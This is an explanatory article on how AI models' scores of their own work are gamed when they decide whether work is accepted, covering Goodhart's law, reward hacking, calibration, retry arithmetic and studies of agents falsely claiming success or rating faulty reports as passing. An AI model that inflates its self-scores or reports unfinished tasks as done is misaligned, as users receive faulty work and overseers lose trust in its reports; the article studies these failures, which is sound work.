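# Gaming of self-reported AI quality scores that decide whether work is accepted

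## What is a self-reported quality score, and what changes when it decides acceptance?

A self-reported quality score is a rating that an AI model gives its own work. Developers who build products on language models (systems that produce text or code from written instructions) often ask for this rating, and some use it to decide whether to accept the work. In a typical pipeline, a model writes a report and then rates it from 1 to 10. If the rating is 8 or higher, the report goes to the user; otherwise, the model revises the report and rates it again.

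True quality is how good the report is by the user's standard, whether or not anyone measures it. The self-score is the model's rating of the report. The term also covers a stated confidence, a claim of success, and the same model's verdict when it is prompted again to act as a judge. The generator is the model role that writes the report, and the judge is the role that scores it; one model may play both. The rule "accept at 8 or above" is an acceptance gate. Nobody in the pipeline measures true quality, so the self-score serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Gaming means passing the gate without the improvement in true quality that passing is meant to indicate.

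Suppose a gate receives 100 drafts, 60 good and 40 faulty, and accepts 54 of the good ones and 10 of the faulty ones. Its false acceptance rate, the share of faulty drafts it accepts on one attempt, is 10 in 40, or 25%. The precision of accepted work, the share of accepted drafts that are good, is 54 in 64, or about 84%. Precision depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the gate. If only 20 of the 100 drafts were good and the gate erred at the same rates, it would accept 18 good drafts and 20 faulty ones, and precision would fall to 47%. Neither figure can be calculated from the self-scores alone, because both require outside evidence, meaning information about quality that the generator did not write, such as test results, the state of a database or a human rating.

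One published gate of this kind is the *Self-Reflection Quality Gate*, an instruction file for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, usually with software tools) that look for security flaws in computer code. After its analysis, the agent scores its own output from 1 to 10 on completeness, accuracy, actionability, consistency and coverage, and every score must reach 8. If a score is lower, the agent goes back to that category, at most twice. If any score is still below 8, it delivers the output anyway, with a note on what fell short and why. The gate is part of Awesome Copilot's *Audit Integrity Skill*, which developers can add to GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. The skill's page on the skills.sh directory shows 215 installs since it was first listed there in April 2026, so the skill is better evidence that people publish such gates than that many people run them.

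*Blueprint Mode v39*, an instruction file for a coding agent from the same collection, calls its self-scored rubric a "non-negotiable quality gate" and has the agent mark a task as failed after three unsuccessful rounds. Scores above 8 pass and scores below 8 fail, which leaves the agent to decide whether a score of exactly 8 passes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* suggests a prompt that tells the model to write its own rubric of five to seven categories, keep it from the user, and start again unless its answer earns top marks in every category. OpenAI reports that early users found such prompts improved output quality, but it gives no measurements.

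### From watching a score to acting on it

Suppose first that the pipeline only records the self-score and delivers every report. The score may mislead someone who reads the log, but it doesn't affect which reports reach the user. Even a biased score can be informative here. Self-scores are often too high, but if a model rated every report exactly two points too high, the ranking would still be correct.

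If an outside party, such as a human editor, gives the score and the pipeline accepts only reports rated 8 or above, the score becomes a filter. Manheim and Garrabrant call a measure that someone uses to make decisions a "metric" in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). The editor's scoring errors can now let a faulty report through or keep a good one out. Because reports that please this editor are accepted, the generator can also adapt to the editor's preferences, but it can still change the score only by changing the report.

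When a self-reported score decides acceptance, the model that wrote the report also assigns the score, so the score can rise because the report improved or because the scoring became more lenient. The model's scoring is also likely to miss the same problems as its writing. If it left out a section because it didn't recognize the need for one, it may not lower the score for the omission. An editor makes mistakes too, but is less likely to make the same ones.

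Awesome Copilot's *copilot-goal-skill* tries to separate doing the work from judging it by alternating between a Builder agent, which does the work, and an Inspector agent, which judges it without seeing the Builder's earlier conversation. If both agents run on the same underlying model, the Inspector's verdict is still a self-score, although the Builder's reasoning has not influenced it. GitLab's *Plan readiness scoring*, a design document for scoring a plan before a coding agent carries it out, leaves open whether a simple rule applied to the text, a background job or a language model will compute the score.

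### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem: any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was the school achievement test, which can be a fair indicator under ordinary teaching but loses its value when the score becomes the aim of teaching.

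Goodhart's law predicts that the self-score will track true quality less closely once the report pipeline acts on it. Campbell's law adds that the way reports are written will shift towards whatever earns an 8.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind these effects. Their basic model is an acceptance gate. A regulator sets the rule but cannot observe the goal G, so it permits every state in which a metric M reaches a threshold c. In the running example, the regulator is the pipeline's owner, M is the self-score and c is 8.

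Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting reports with a high M also selects for large positive errors. Suppose that true quality averages 6, the error averages zero, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The expected true quality of a report with self-score m is then 6 + (m − 6)/2, so a report that scores 8 has an expected true quality of 7, and one that scores 10 has an expected true quality of 8. Although the scores are unbiased overall, they overstate, on average, the quality of the reports that pass.

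Opinions differ on how serious this is. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act in, says it appears to be the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics supplies the correction. Each view is right about part of the problem. An owner who knows the size of the error can read an 8 as a 7, but the correction does not reveal which of the reports scored 8 is really a 5, and estimating the size of the error requires outside evidence.

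El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Long tails, where very large discrepancies are not especially rare, make the harmful outcome more likely. A self-score in the report pipeline that is usually about right can therefore still be a bad target if it is occasionally wrong by a wide margin.

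In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high scores produces work so unlike ordinary work that the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The owner may have checked the self-scores against human ratings on ordinary first drafts and found good agreement, but that check is little guide to reports that have been revised many times to raise their scores. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour can be sharp and come with little warning.

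Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes on something connected with the score. Good reports tend to cite evidence, and a judge may reward citations for that reason. If the owner tells the model to add more citations, the self-score rises but the analysis does not change. Manheim and Garrabrant call the most direct form metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who raises pupils' grades by changing them, without the pupils learning anything. An owner who rewrites the scoring prompt until more reports reach 8 does much the same.

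Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A model trained on whether its reports pass may have learned to produce passing scores regardless of what the owner wanted them to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant compare incentive schemes of this kind to the (possibly legendary) reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. They treat the teacher who alters grades as a causal case only if the teacher is the regulator, and as an adversarial case if the teacher is a separate agent. A self-scoring model is like the separate teacher because it does the work and grades it under a rule that someone else set.

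### Reward hacking

Machine learning has its own name for this family of failures. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, researchers speak of reward hacking when optimisation raises a proxy reward while the true objective stalls or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

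J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The self-score in the running example is hackable if one way of writing reports averages 8.4 on the self-score and 6 in true quality, while another averages 7.6 and 7.

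Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot cleaning a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a proxy may leave things out as long as the omitted things together do not outweigh any single thing it keeps. The same constraint applies to a scoring rubric for reports, and few rubric writers could be confident that they have met it.

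Among all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. But for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, more useful unhackable proxies exist. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In an earlier experiment they cite, optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

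*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) summarises a milder, more practical definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and call it hackable if the policy that does best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the report pipeline, the reference policy is the model's ordinary writing before anyone optimised the score, so the score is hackable if the optimised reports are worse than the ordinary ones.

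An AI can game an acceptance gate without meeting either definition. Skalse and colleagues explicitly allow an unhackable proxy to rise while true quality stays level, and at an acceptance gate that is enough to do damage. If a faulty report's self-score goes from 7 to 8 with no change in substance, the report is no worse than before, but the user now receives it.

### How pressure reaches the score

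Four practices can push self-scores up. The pipeline may retry, discarding each failed report and requesting a new one until one passes. It may also show the model the low score or a critique and have it revise the same report. Developers may tune the prompts, keeping whichever wording passes most often, or train the model so that high-scoring reports become more likely. Retrying and revising happen within a single job and don't change the model, whereas the effects of tuning and training carry over to every later job.

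A score can be gamed without anyone intending it. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search process that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, so a developer who tries five prompts and keeps the one with the best pass rate is optimising. A model can also give its report an 8 because it has overlooked a missing section. This involves no deception, but the gate has still been gamed in the sense that a pass no longer shows that the work is good enough.

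A model deceives deliberately only when it judges that the work falls short but reports a passing score anyway to get it accepted. Some designers plainly have this in mind. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop Command* for its coding agent, Claude Code, feeds the agent the same prompt again each time it tries to stop. A user can set a "completion promise", a statement that the agent may output only when it is true, and the command forbids the agent from making a false promise to escape the loop. The official wording quoted in *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, a critical forum post, extends the ban to cases where the agent believes the task is impossible.

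Such a rule addresses lying, but it cannot help when an agent wrongly concludes that its work is finished. That agent follows the rule and leaves the loop with the fault still in place. How an agent is allowed to exit also affects its incentive to lie. The *Self-Reflection Quality Gate* lets an agent deliver substandard work after two reworks if it admits the shortfall, so it can report a low score honestly and still exit. In the Ralph loop, an agent that cannot finish has no honest way out unless the user has set a maximum number of iterations.

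## How well does an AI's score of its own work track its quality?

A self-score can be accurate in two senses. It is calibrated if its values match how often the work is good, so that 80% of the reports scored 0.8 are good. It discriminates if good reports score higher than faulty ones. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

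The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the scores and the share of outputs that are correct. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random scores have 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that faulty outputs tend to score higher than good ones.

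An owner with outside evidence can adjust the scores, for example by reading an 8 as a 7. This corrects poor calibration but not poor discrimination, because the reports stay in the same order. The table shows three invented scorers, each rating the same 100 reports, 60 good and 40 faulty. The owner wants at least 95% of accepted reports to be good.

| Scorer | Scores it gives | Calibrated? | AUROC | Reports the gate can accept |
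|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 to all 100 | Yes | 0.50 | None |
| B | 0.75 to 80 (60 good, 20 faulty); 0 to 20 (all faulty) | Yes | 0.75 | None |
| C | 0.9 to 30 (all good); 0.8 to 70 (30 good, 40 faulty) | No | 0.75 | 30 |

B and C have the same AUROC and B is better calibrated, but only C is useful to this owner. B identifies some of the worst reports but doesn't separate the other faulty ones from the good ones. C separates good reports from faulty ones at the top of its range, where a strict gate has its threshold. Summary figures can hide this difference. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (2026) found that models with similar calibration error can perform very differently on a decision-based measure, because some make highly overconfident errors.

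### Stated confidence at an acceptance gate

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared scoring methods by the share of answers a gate could accept at a target accuracy. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answer 10,705 questions. About 98% came from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a supplied passage, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each method, they looked for a score threshold above which the answers met the target accuracy. Accepting every answer gave an accuracy of about 81%.

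Two of the methods were self-scores. In one, the answering model stated a probability along with its answer, and in the other, the same model gave a verdict in a separate call. The token probability is the average probability the answering model assigned to the words of its answer as it produced them. Laya is an off-the-shelf model built to return the probability of a yes-or-no decision. Alves and Vermeersch also trained four classifiers. Three read only the text of the question, passage and answer, and the fourth, a simple classifier called a "confidence head", reads the answering model's internal state.

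| Method | AUROC | ECE | Share accepted at 90% accuracy | Share accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Text classifiers (range of three) | 0.80 | 0.23–0.30 | 73.1–75.2% | 9.0–22.7% |
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

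The stated self-score ties for the best calibration in the table but is the worst gate. It was well calibrated because nearly all its values were close to the model's overall accuracy, much like scorer A above. Across more than 10,000 answers, the self-score took only 8 distinct values and the judge's verdict took 13, so both left few places to put a threshold. A gate set at 0.5 on the self-score accepted almost every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 80% with no gate.

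The confidence head's success suggests that the model's internal state contains information about correctness that its stated score leaves out. Extracting this information required about 75,000 graded answers, and the result carried over only partly to new material. On six question sets not used in training, the head could accept 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, while no other method could accept more than 0.4%.

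These results come from one small model working mostly on one kind of question, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence of what a much larger model could do. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions alone, the same-model judge (0.66) and the head (0.62) scored too close to show which was better. The consultancy Egen AI funded the study and employs both authors, who have not released their code.

Scores also bunch together in much stronger models. *READY or Not* (2026) tested agents, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task where the possible verdicts included "yes" and "medically ambiguous". At three increasingly strict reliability targets, 0.8%, 22.4% and 37.9% of Opus 5's cases needed human review. All of Gemini's cases needed review at the two stricter targets. Across all systems, "medically ambiguous" verdicts had an average stated confidence of 80% but were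 right 34% of the time, while "yes" verdicts had an average confidence of 89% and were right 86% of the time. Within each type of verdict, the signal used to select cases for review had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.67, which is better than chance but weak.

Asking for a number may contribute to a model's overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it answered in words. Timing may matter too. Many self-scoring gates have a model rate its answer immediately after giving it, in the same conversation, and *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models report inflated confidence under those conditions.

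### Agents' claims of success

An agent's statement that it has finished a task is a self-score with only two values. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such statements with what the agents had done. The larger part of the study covers 9,876 trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Agents from eight model families handled tasks such as flight changes and refunds, and the benchmark checked whether the final state of the system matched the task. Advani calls a run a false success when the agent claims to have completed the task but the check shows that it did not.

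The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They falsely claimed success in 36% of these, admitted failure in 44%, and ended ambiguously in the rest. False claims made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, where only the agent could change the system, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani hypothesizes that independent checking reduces false claims, but the telecom figure rests on 15 cases in a single domain, which also differs from the others in other ways.

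Models varied widely in how often they claimed success after failing. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when it falsely claimed success, it tended to argue in that reasoning that the action must have worked, without checking.

Advani sorted the closing messages automatically by searching for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". Human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. The percentages are therefore reasonable estimates, although the sample left out the ambiguous messages, which are the hardest to classify.

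The second part of the study avoids this problem. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, and the benchmark tests the result separately. The agents used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder). Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times that they reported a status, whatever the outcome. A gate can't use a score that never changes to separate good work from bad, and the same is true of the scores from an agent that called all 54 of its changes improvements.

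Advani therefore analysed the two designs that sometimes wrote "fail". They produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and in 1,425 of them, or 75.8%, the agent had written "success". A gate that accepted work based on this field would have a false acceptance rate of about 76%. These designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, and only 589 of those claims were true, a precision of 29%. On tau2-bench the agents completed 82% of their tasks, and up to 93% of their claims of success could have been true. Much of that difference comes from how often the agents succeeded. The AppWorld agents were never wrong when they wrote "fail", so an admission of failure was much better evidence than a claim of success.

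Having another model review the record of a run did little to expose false claims of success. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on tau2-bench. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the record without the agent's closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification. The judges responded to confident wording. When asked to distinguish false successes from admitted failures, they scored between 0.18 and 0.30, far below chance, because they rated the agents that admitted failure as having failed more clearly than those that claimed success.

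Simple classifiers did better, with AUROCs of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and about 0.95 on AppWorld. Advani trained them on word patterns in the tau2-bench records and on the sequence of actions in AppWorld, then tested them on unseen tasks. The AppWorld figure measures how well the classifier separated false claims from admitted failures, so it does not show that the classifier could recognise finished work.

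If staff reviewed the 10% of tau2-bench runs that the classifier found most suspicious, they would catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier also depended on the vocabulary of its domain. Its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the simplest version back to 0.79–0.83.

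Agents can also fail to report work they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in simulated homes, where each had to carry out a task from camera images and then report the result. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. Doubao reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL often kept going until it ran out of steps without reporting anything. A gate that relied on its reports would have rejected more than half of its completed work.

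### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. In a 2024 study of news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, likewise found that a proof-writing model tends to call its own flawed proofs correct.

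In early experiments of this kind, a model's preference for its own summaries was not necessarily bias, because a model that writes better summaries than its rivals ought to prefer them. Later researchers therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a second problem remains. If the judge answered a question wrongly, it probably finds that question hard, so it may also struggle to recognise the right answer and choose almost at random. It will then often pick its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards its own work.

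Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model. They then calculate

surplus = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers the other model's wrong answer),

where the alternative in each comparison is the same better answer. Only the surplus counts as self-preference. They reproduced four earlier sets of experiments with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. In 44% of the experiments the bias vanished or reversed, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

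They also report that judge uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, but their abstract uses this figure for a slightly different quantity, so individual results are a safer guide. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 chose its own inferior answer with an average probability of 37.6%, and the surplus was 4.9 percentage points. For the 32-billion version, the probability was 22.3% and the surplus was 11.9 points. The larger model made fewer such errors, but a larger share of them were specific to its own answers. Gemma 2 9B had a surplus of 22.9 points. The control therefore removes a large part of the reported bias, but some models still show a real bias.

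The correction matters more for explaining why an acceptance gate passes faulty work than for estimating the harm. A judge that passes its own faulty report because it cannot tell good from bad does as much harm as one that is partial to its own writing. But replacing the judge with another model of similar ability would address only the partiality. In these experiments, judges chose between two answers, whereas most gates use a score for a single output, so the size of the surplus may differ there.

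### Tasks on which self-scores are informative

Self-scores have done best on questions with short, definite answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a confidence gate on 11 models, using 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Each model listed the information it needed to answer a question, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9% with the gate, and every model improved. The models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

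The gate also blocked many correct answers. Correct answers fell from about 87% of all questions to about 79%, and by Şenol's count only 31% of the refusals were warranted. The threshold made little difference over most of its range. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%, which again suggests that the scores were bunched near the top. The models rated their confidence before answering, so a finished answer could not inflate the ratings. The study is therefore good evidence that models can predict, to some extent, whether they will answer correctly, but weaker evidence of how well they grade finished work.

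*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models on grading students' chemistry and science answers and concluded that asking a model how confident it is in a grade is a practical way to find the reliable grades. Here too, the confidence values were clustered near the top of the scale, so a threshold that sounds strict, such as 0.8, may accept nearly everything. The study therefore advises setting the threshold from the scores that a model actually gives.

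Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, examined a related arrangement in which a small model scores the cases where its stated confidence is high and passes the rest to a larger model. The study used 2,100 expert-scored decisions about students' maths conversations with an AI. If the small model states about the same confidence for every case, its confidence can't be used to identify the hard ones.

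*The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, measured how much of the tools' output people had to review. When a tool gave no confidence signal, they had to review everything. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The two requirements were introduced together, so the reduction can't be attributed to confidence alone. When the tool also had to verify its own work, the share fell only slightly further, to 44%, but the work took 2.3 times as long and errors exceeded the limit.

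An AI's score of its own work seems to be less informative when the work is longer and its success depends on something outside the text. *Does confidence gating work?*, a small study posted on a forum, covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' stated confidence was a meaningful signal on structured questions but was of little use on software engineering tasks. A likely reason is that a model answering a factual question is judging its own knowledge, whereas a program repair also has to work with code that the model may have misread or never opened.

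Difficulty also matters within a single type of task. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a preregistered study by Noam Michael and colleagues of GPT-4o, ChatGPT and o3, all older OpenAI models. The models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In Advani's AppWorld results, agents falsely claimed success in a larger share of their failures on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). Both findings can be true, because Advani counted only failures, while Michael and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy over all answers. If the pattern Michael and colleagues found also holds for report writing, an owner who sets the threshold using easy reports will let through a larger share of faulty ones when the work gets harder.

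## Why does retrying until the score passes let faulty work through?

Retrying can let faulty work through even if the model learns nothing between attempts. The pipeline sends the same prompt each time, without the earlier reports or their scores, so each attempt is independent. The user receives the first report that passes, which can be a faulty one with a lenient score.

Suppose the model can't do a certain task at all, so every report it writes is faulty, and let a be the gate's false acceptance rate. One faulty report fails the gate with probability 1 − a, and k of them in a row fail with probability (1 − a)^k. The pipeline therefore accepts faulty work within k attempts with probability

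1 − (1 − a)^k.

With a = 0.1 and k = 10, this probability is 65%, so a gate that rejects nine in ten faulty reports still lets faulty work through on about two thirds of such tasks. At the false acceptance rate of about 76% that Advani's AppWorld results imply, two attempts would raise it to 94%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every faulty report has the same chance of passing. This assumption fails if a model repeats the same mistake and misses it every time. In the extreme case, faulty reports on 10% of the impossible tasks pass the gate on every attempt, and those on the other 90% never pass. The average false acceptance rate is still 10%, but ten attempts let through no more faulty work than one. Real pipelines probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

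### Hard tasks get more attempts

Most pipelines handle a mixture of tasks. Suppose the model can do half of them, with an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and can't do the other half. The gate accepts 90% of good reports and 10% of faulty ones. The table gives the results as shares of all tasks, except for precision.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted | Good work delivered | Faulty work delivered | Precision of accepted work |
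|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 36% | 6% | 86% |
| 2 | 56% | 45% | 11% | 81% |
| 3 | 63% | 48% | 15% | 76% |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 34% | 59% |
| No limit | 100% | 49% | 51% | 49% |

After three attempts, the pipeline has delivered nearly all the good work it ever will. Raising the limit from three to ten adds less than one percentage point of good work but 19 points of faulty work. An owner who watches only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 42% to 83% and might conclude the pipeline had improved.

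Precision falls because hard tasks get more attempts. Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt leaves 58 without an accepted report, of which the model can do 13 and can't do 45. So the second attempt goes mostly to tasks the model can't do, and the third almost entirely. Reports accepted on the first attempt are good 86% of the time, compared with 66% on the second and 37% on the third.

If all tasks were equally hard, precision would not fall. Let the model have a 40% chance of success on every attempt at every task. One attempt again accepts 42% of tasks at 86% precision. Ten attempts accept 99.6% of tasks, and precision is still 86%. In general, if an attempt is good with probability p and the gate accepts good reports with probability g, then

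precision = pg / (pg + (1 − p)a).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the probability of delivering good work within k attempts at a single task is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^k),

where s = pg + (1 − p)a is the chance that one attempt passes. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but precision limits how often the accepted report is good.

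*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise finds that when a pipeline resamples until a verifier accepts, accuracy converges to the verifier's precision. For a mixture of tasks, it converges to the average of the precision on each task. In the example, precision is 97% on the tasks the model can do and zero on the rest, which gives the 49% in the last row. An owner who measures precision only on first attempts will find 86% and overestimate the accuracy with retries.

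Difficulty is often this uneven in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, has an average success rate of 27% on problems from the MATH dataset. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar reports that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that hard inputs also tend to produce longer outputs. The attempts least likely to succeed therefore tend to use the most compute.

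Errors add up when a task has several steps and the pipeline retries each one until it passes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) concludes that allowing more retries makes such a pipeline less likely to run out of attempts but doesn't increase the share of accepted steps that are correct. If that share is 95%, ten accepted steps are all correct only about 60% of the time, unless a later step repairs an earlier mistake.

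### Regenerating a report and re-scoring it

The same reasoning applies when quality is a matter of degree. The earlier example of regressional Goodhart is one case of a general formula. If average quality is μ, the expected quality of a report with score m is

μ + r(m − μ), where r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Statisticians call this pull towards the average "regression to the mean". In the earlier example, quality averaged 6, both standard deviations were 1 and r was one half. With a gate at 8, accepted reports have an average score of 8.6 and an average true quality of 7.3. Only 18% of them have a true quality of 8 or more.

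Each time a pipeline regenerates the report, both the report's quality and the error in its score can change. If all tasks are equally hard, allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks with an accepted report from 8% to 56%, and the accepted reports still average 7.3. A passing score is still some evidence of quality, because a better report is more likely to pass.

Scoring the same report again changes the random error in its score but not its quality. A report of quality 6 has a 2.3% chance of passing on one scoring and a 21% chance of passing at least once in ten. If the pipeline scores each report up to ten times and accepts it as soon as it passes, it accepts 34% of reports instead of 8%. The average quality of accepted reports falls from 7.3 to 6.9, and the share that deserve an 8 falls from 18% to about 7%. With unlimited scorings, every report would eventually pass,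 and the average would fall to 6, the same as with no gate.

Software tests can produce this effect too. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), models repeatedly attempted problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. Some of the generated code relied on the order of items in a collection that has no fixed order, so it passed on some runs and failed on others. Rerunning such tests until they pass makes the code look correct without changing it.

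Re-scoring helps if the pipeline averages the scores instead of waiting for a passing one. The average of nine independent scores has one ninth the error variance of a single score, so an average of 8 would imply an expected quality of 7.8 in the example above. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary between scores, and repeated scores usually share some errors. For example, a judge that overlooks a missing section once may overlook it every time.

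Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, using eight language-model judges and answers to two question sets. Each verdict came from a randomly chosen judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, acceptance rose slightly for both, from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote often confirmed the error. Scoring the same answer repeatedly with a single model would probably help even less, because its errors are likely to be more alike than those of eight different judges.

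### When scoring errors are occasionally very large

If the errors are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates a better report, although the expected gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. This may not hold if the errors have the long (or heavy) tails that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warned of.

Suppose a scorer is exactly right 98% of the time and gives a 10 regardless of the report the other 2%. True quality again averages 6, with a standard deviation of 1. A gate at 8 accepts reports with an average quality of about 7.3. Raising the threshold to 9 lowers that average to 6.2, because reports that deserve a 9 are so rare that the mistaken 10s now far outnumber them.

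Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They model the score as quality plus an independent error, accept only work that scores above a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with quality, the expected quality of accepted work returns to the average for all work. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper bound, expected quality rises without limit. They explain that when a sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the cause is usually one extreme value. So when only the error has a heavy tail, a very high score most likely comes from a very large error.

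A fixed gate at 8 applies limited pressure of this kind, because retrying does not raise the threshold. The pressure grows if the owner responds to faulty work by demanding a 9 or a 10, or if the pipeline generates many reports and keeps the highest-scoring one. Scores on a 10-point scale can't have a heavy tail in the mathematical sense, but as the example shows, they can behave as if they did over the range that matters.

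Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which score outputs during training. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small, and sampling seldom reaches the most extreme scores.

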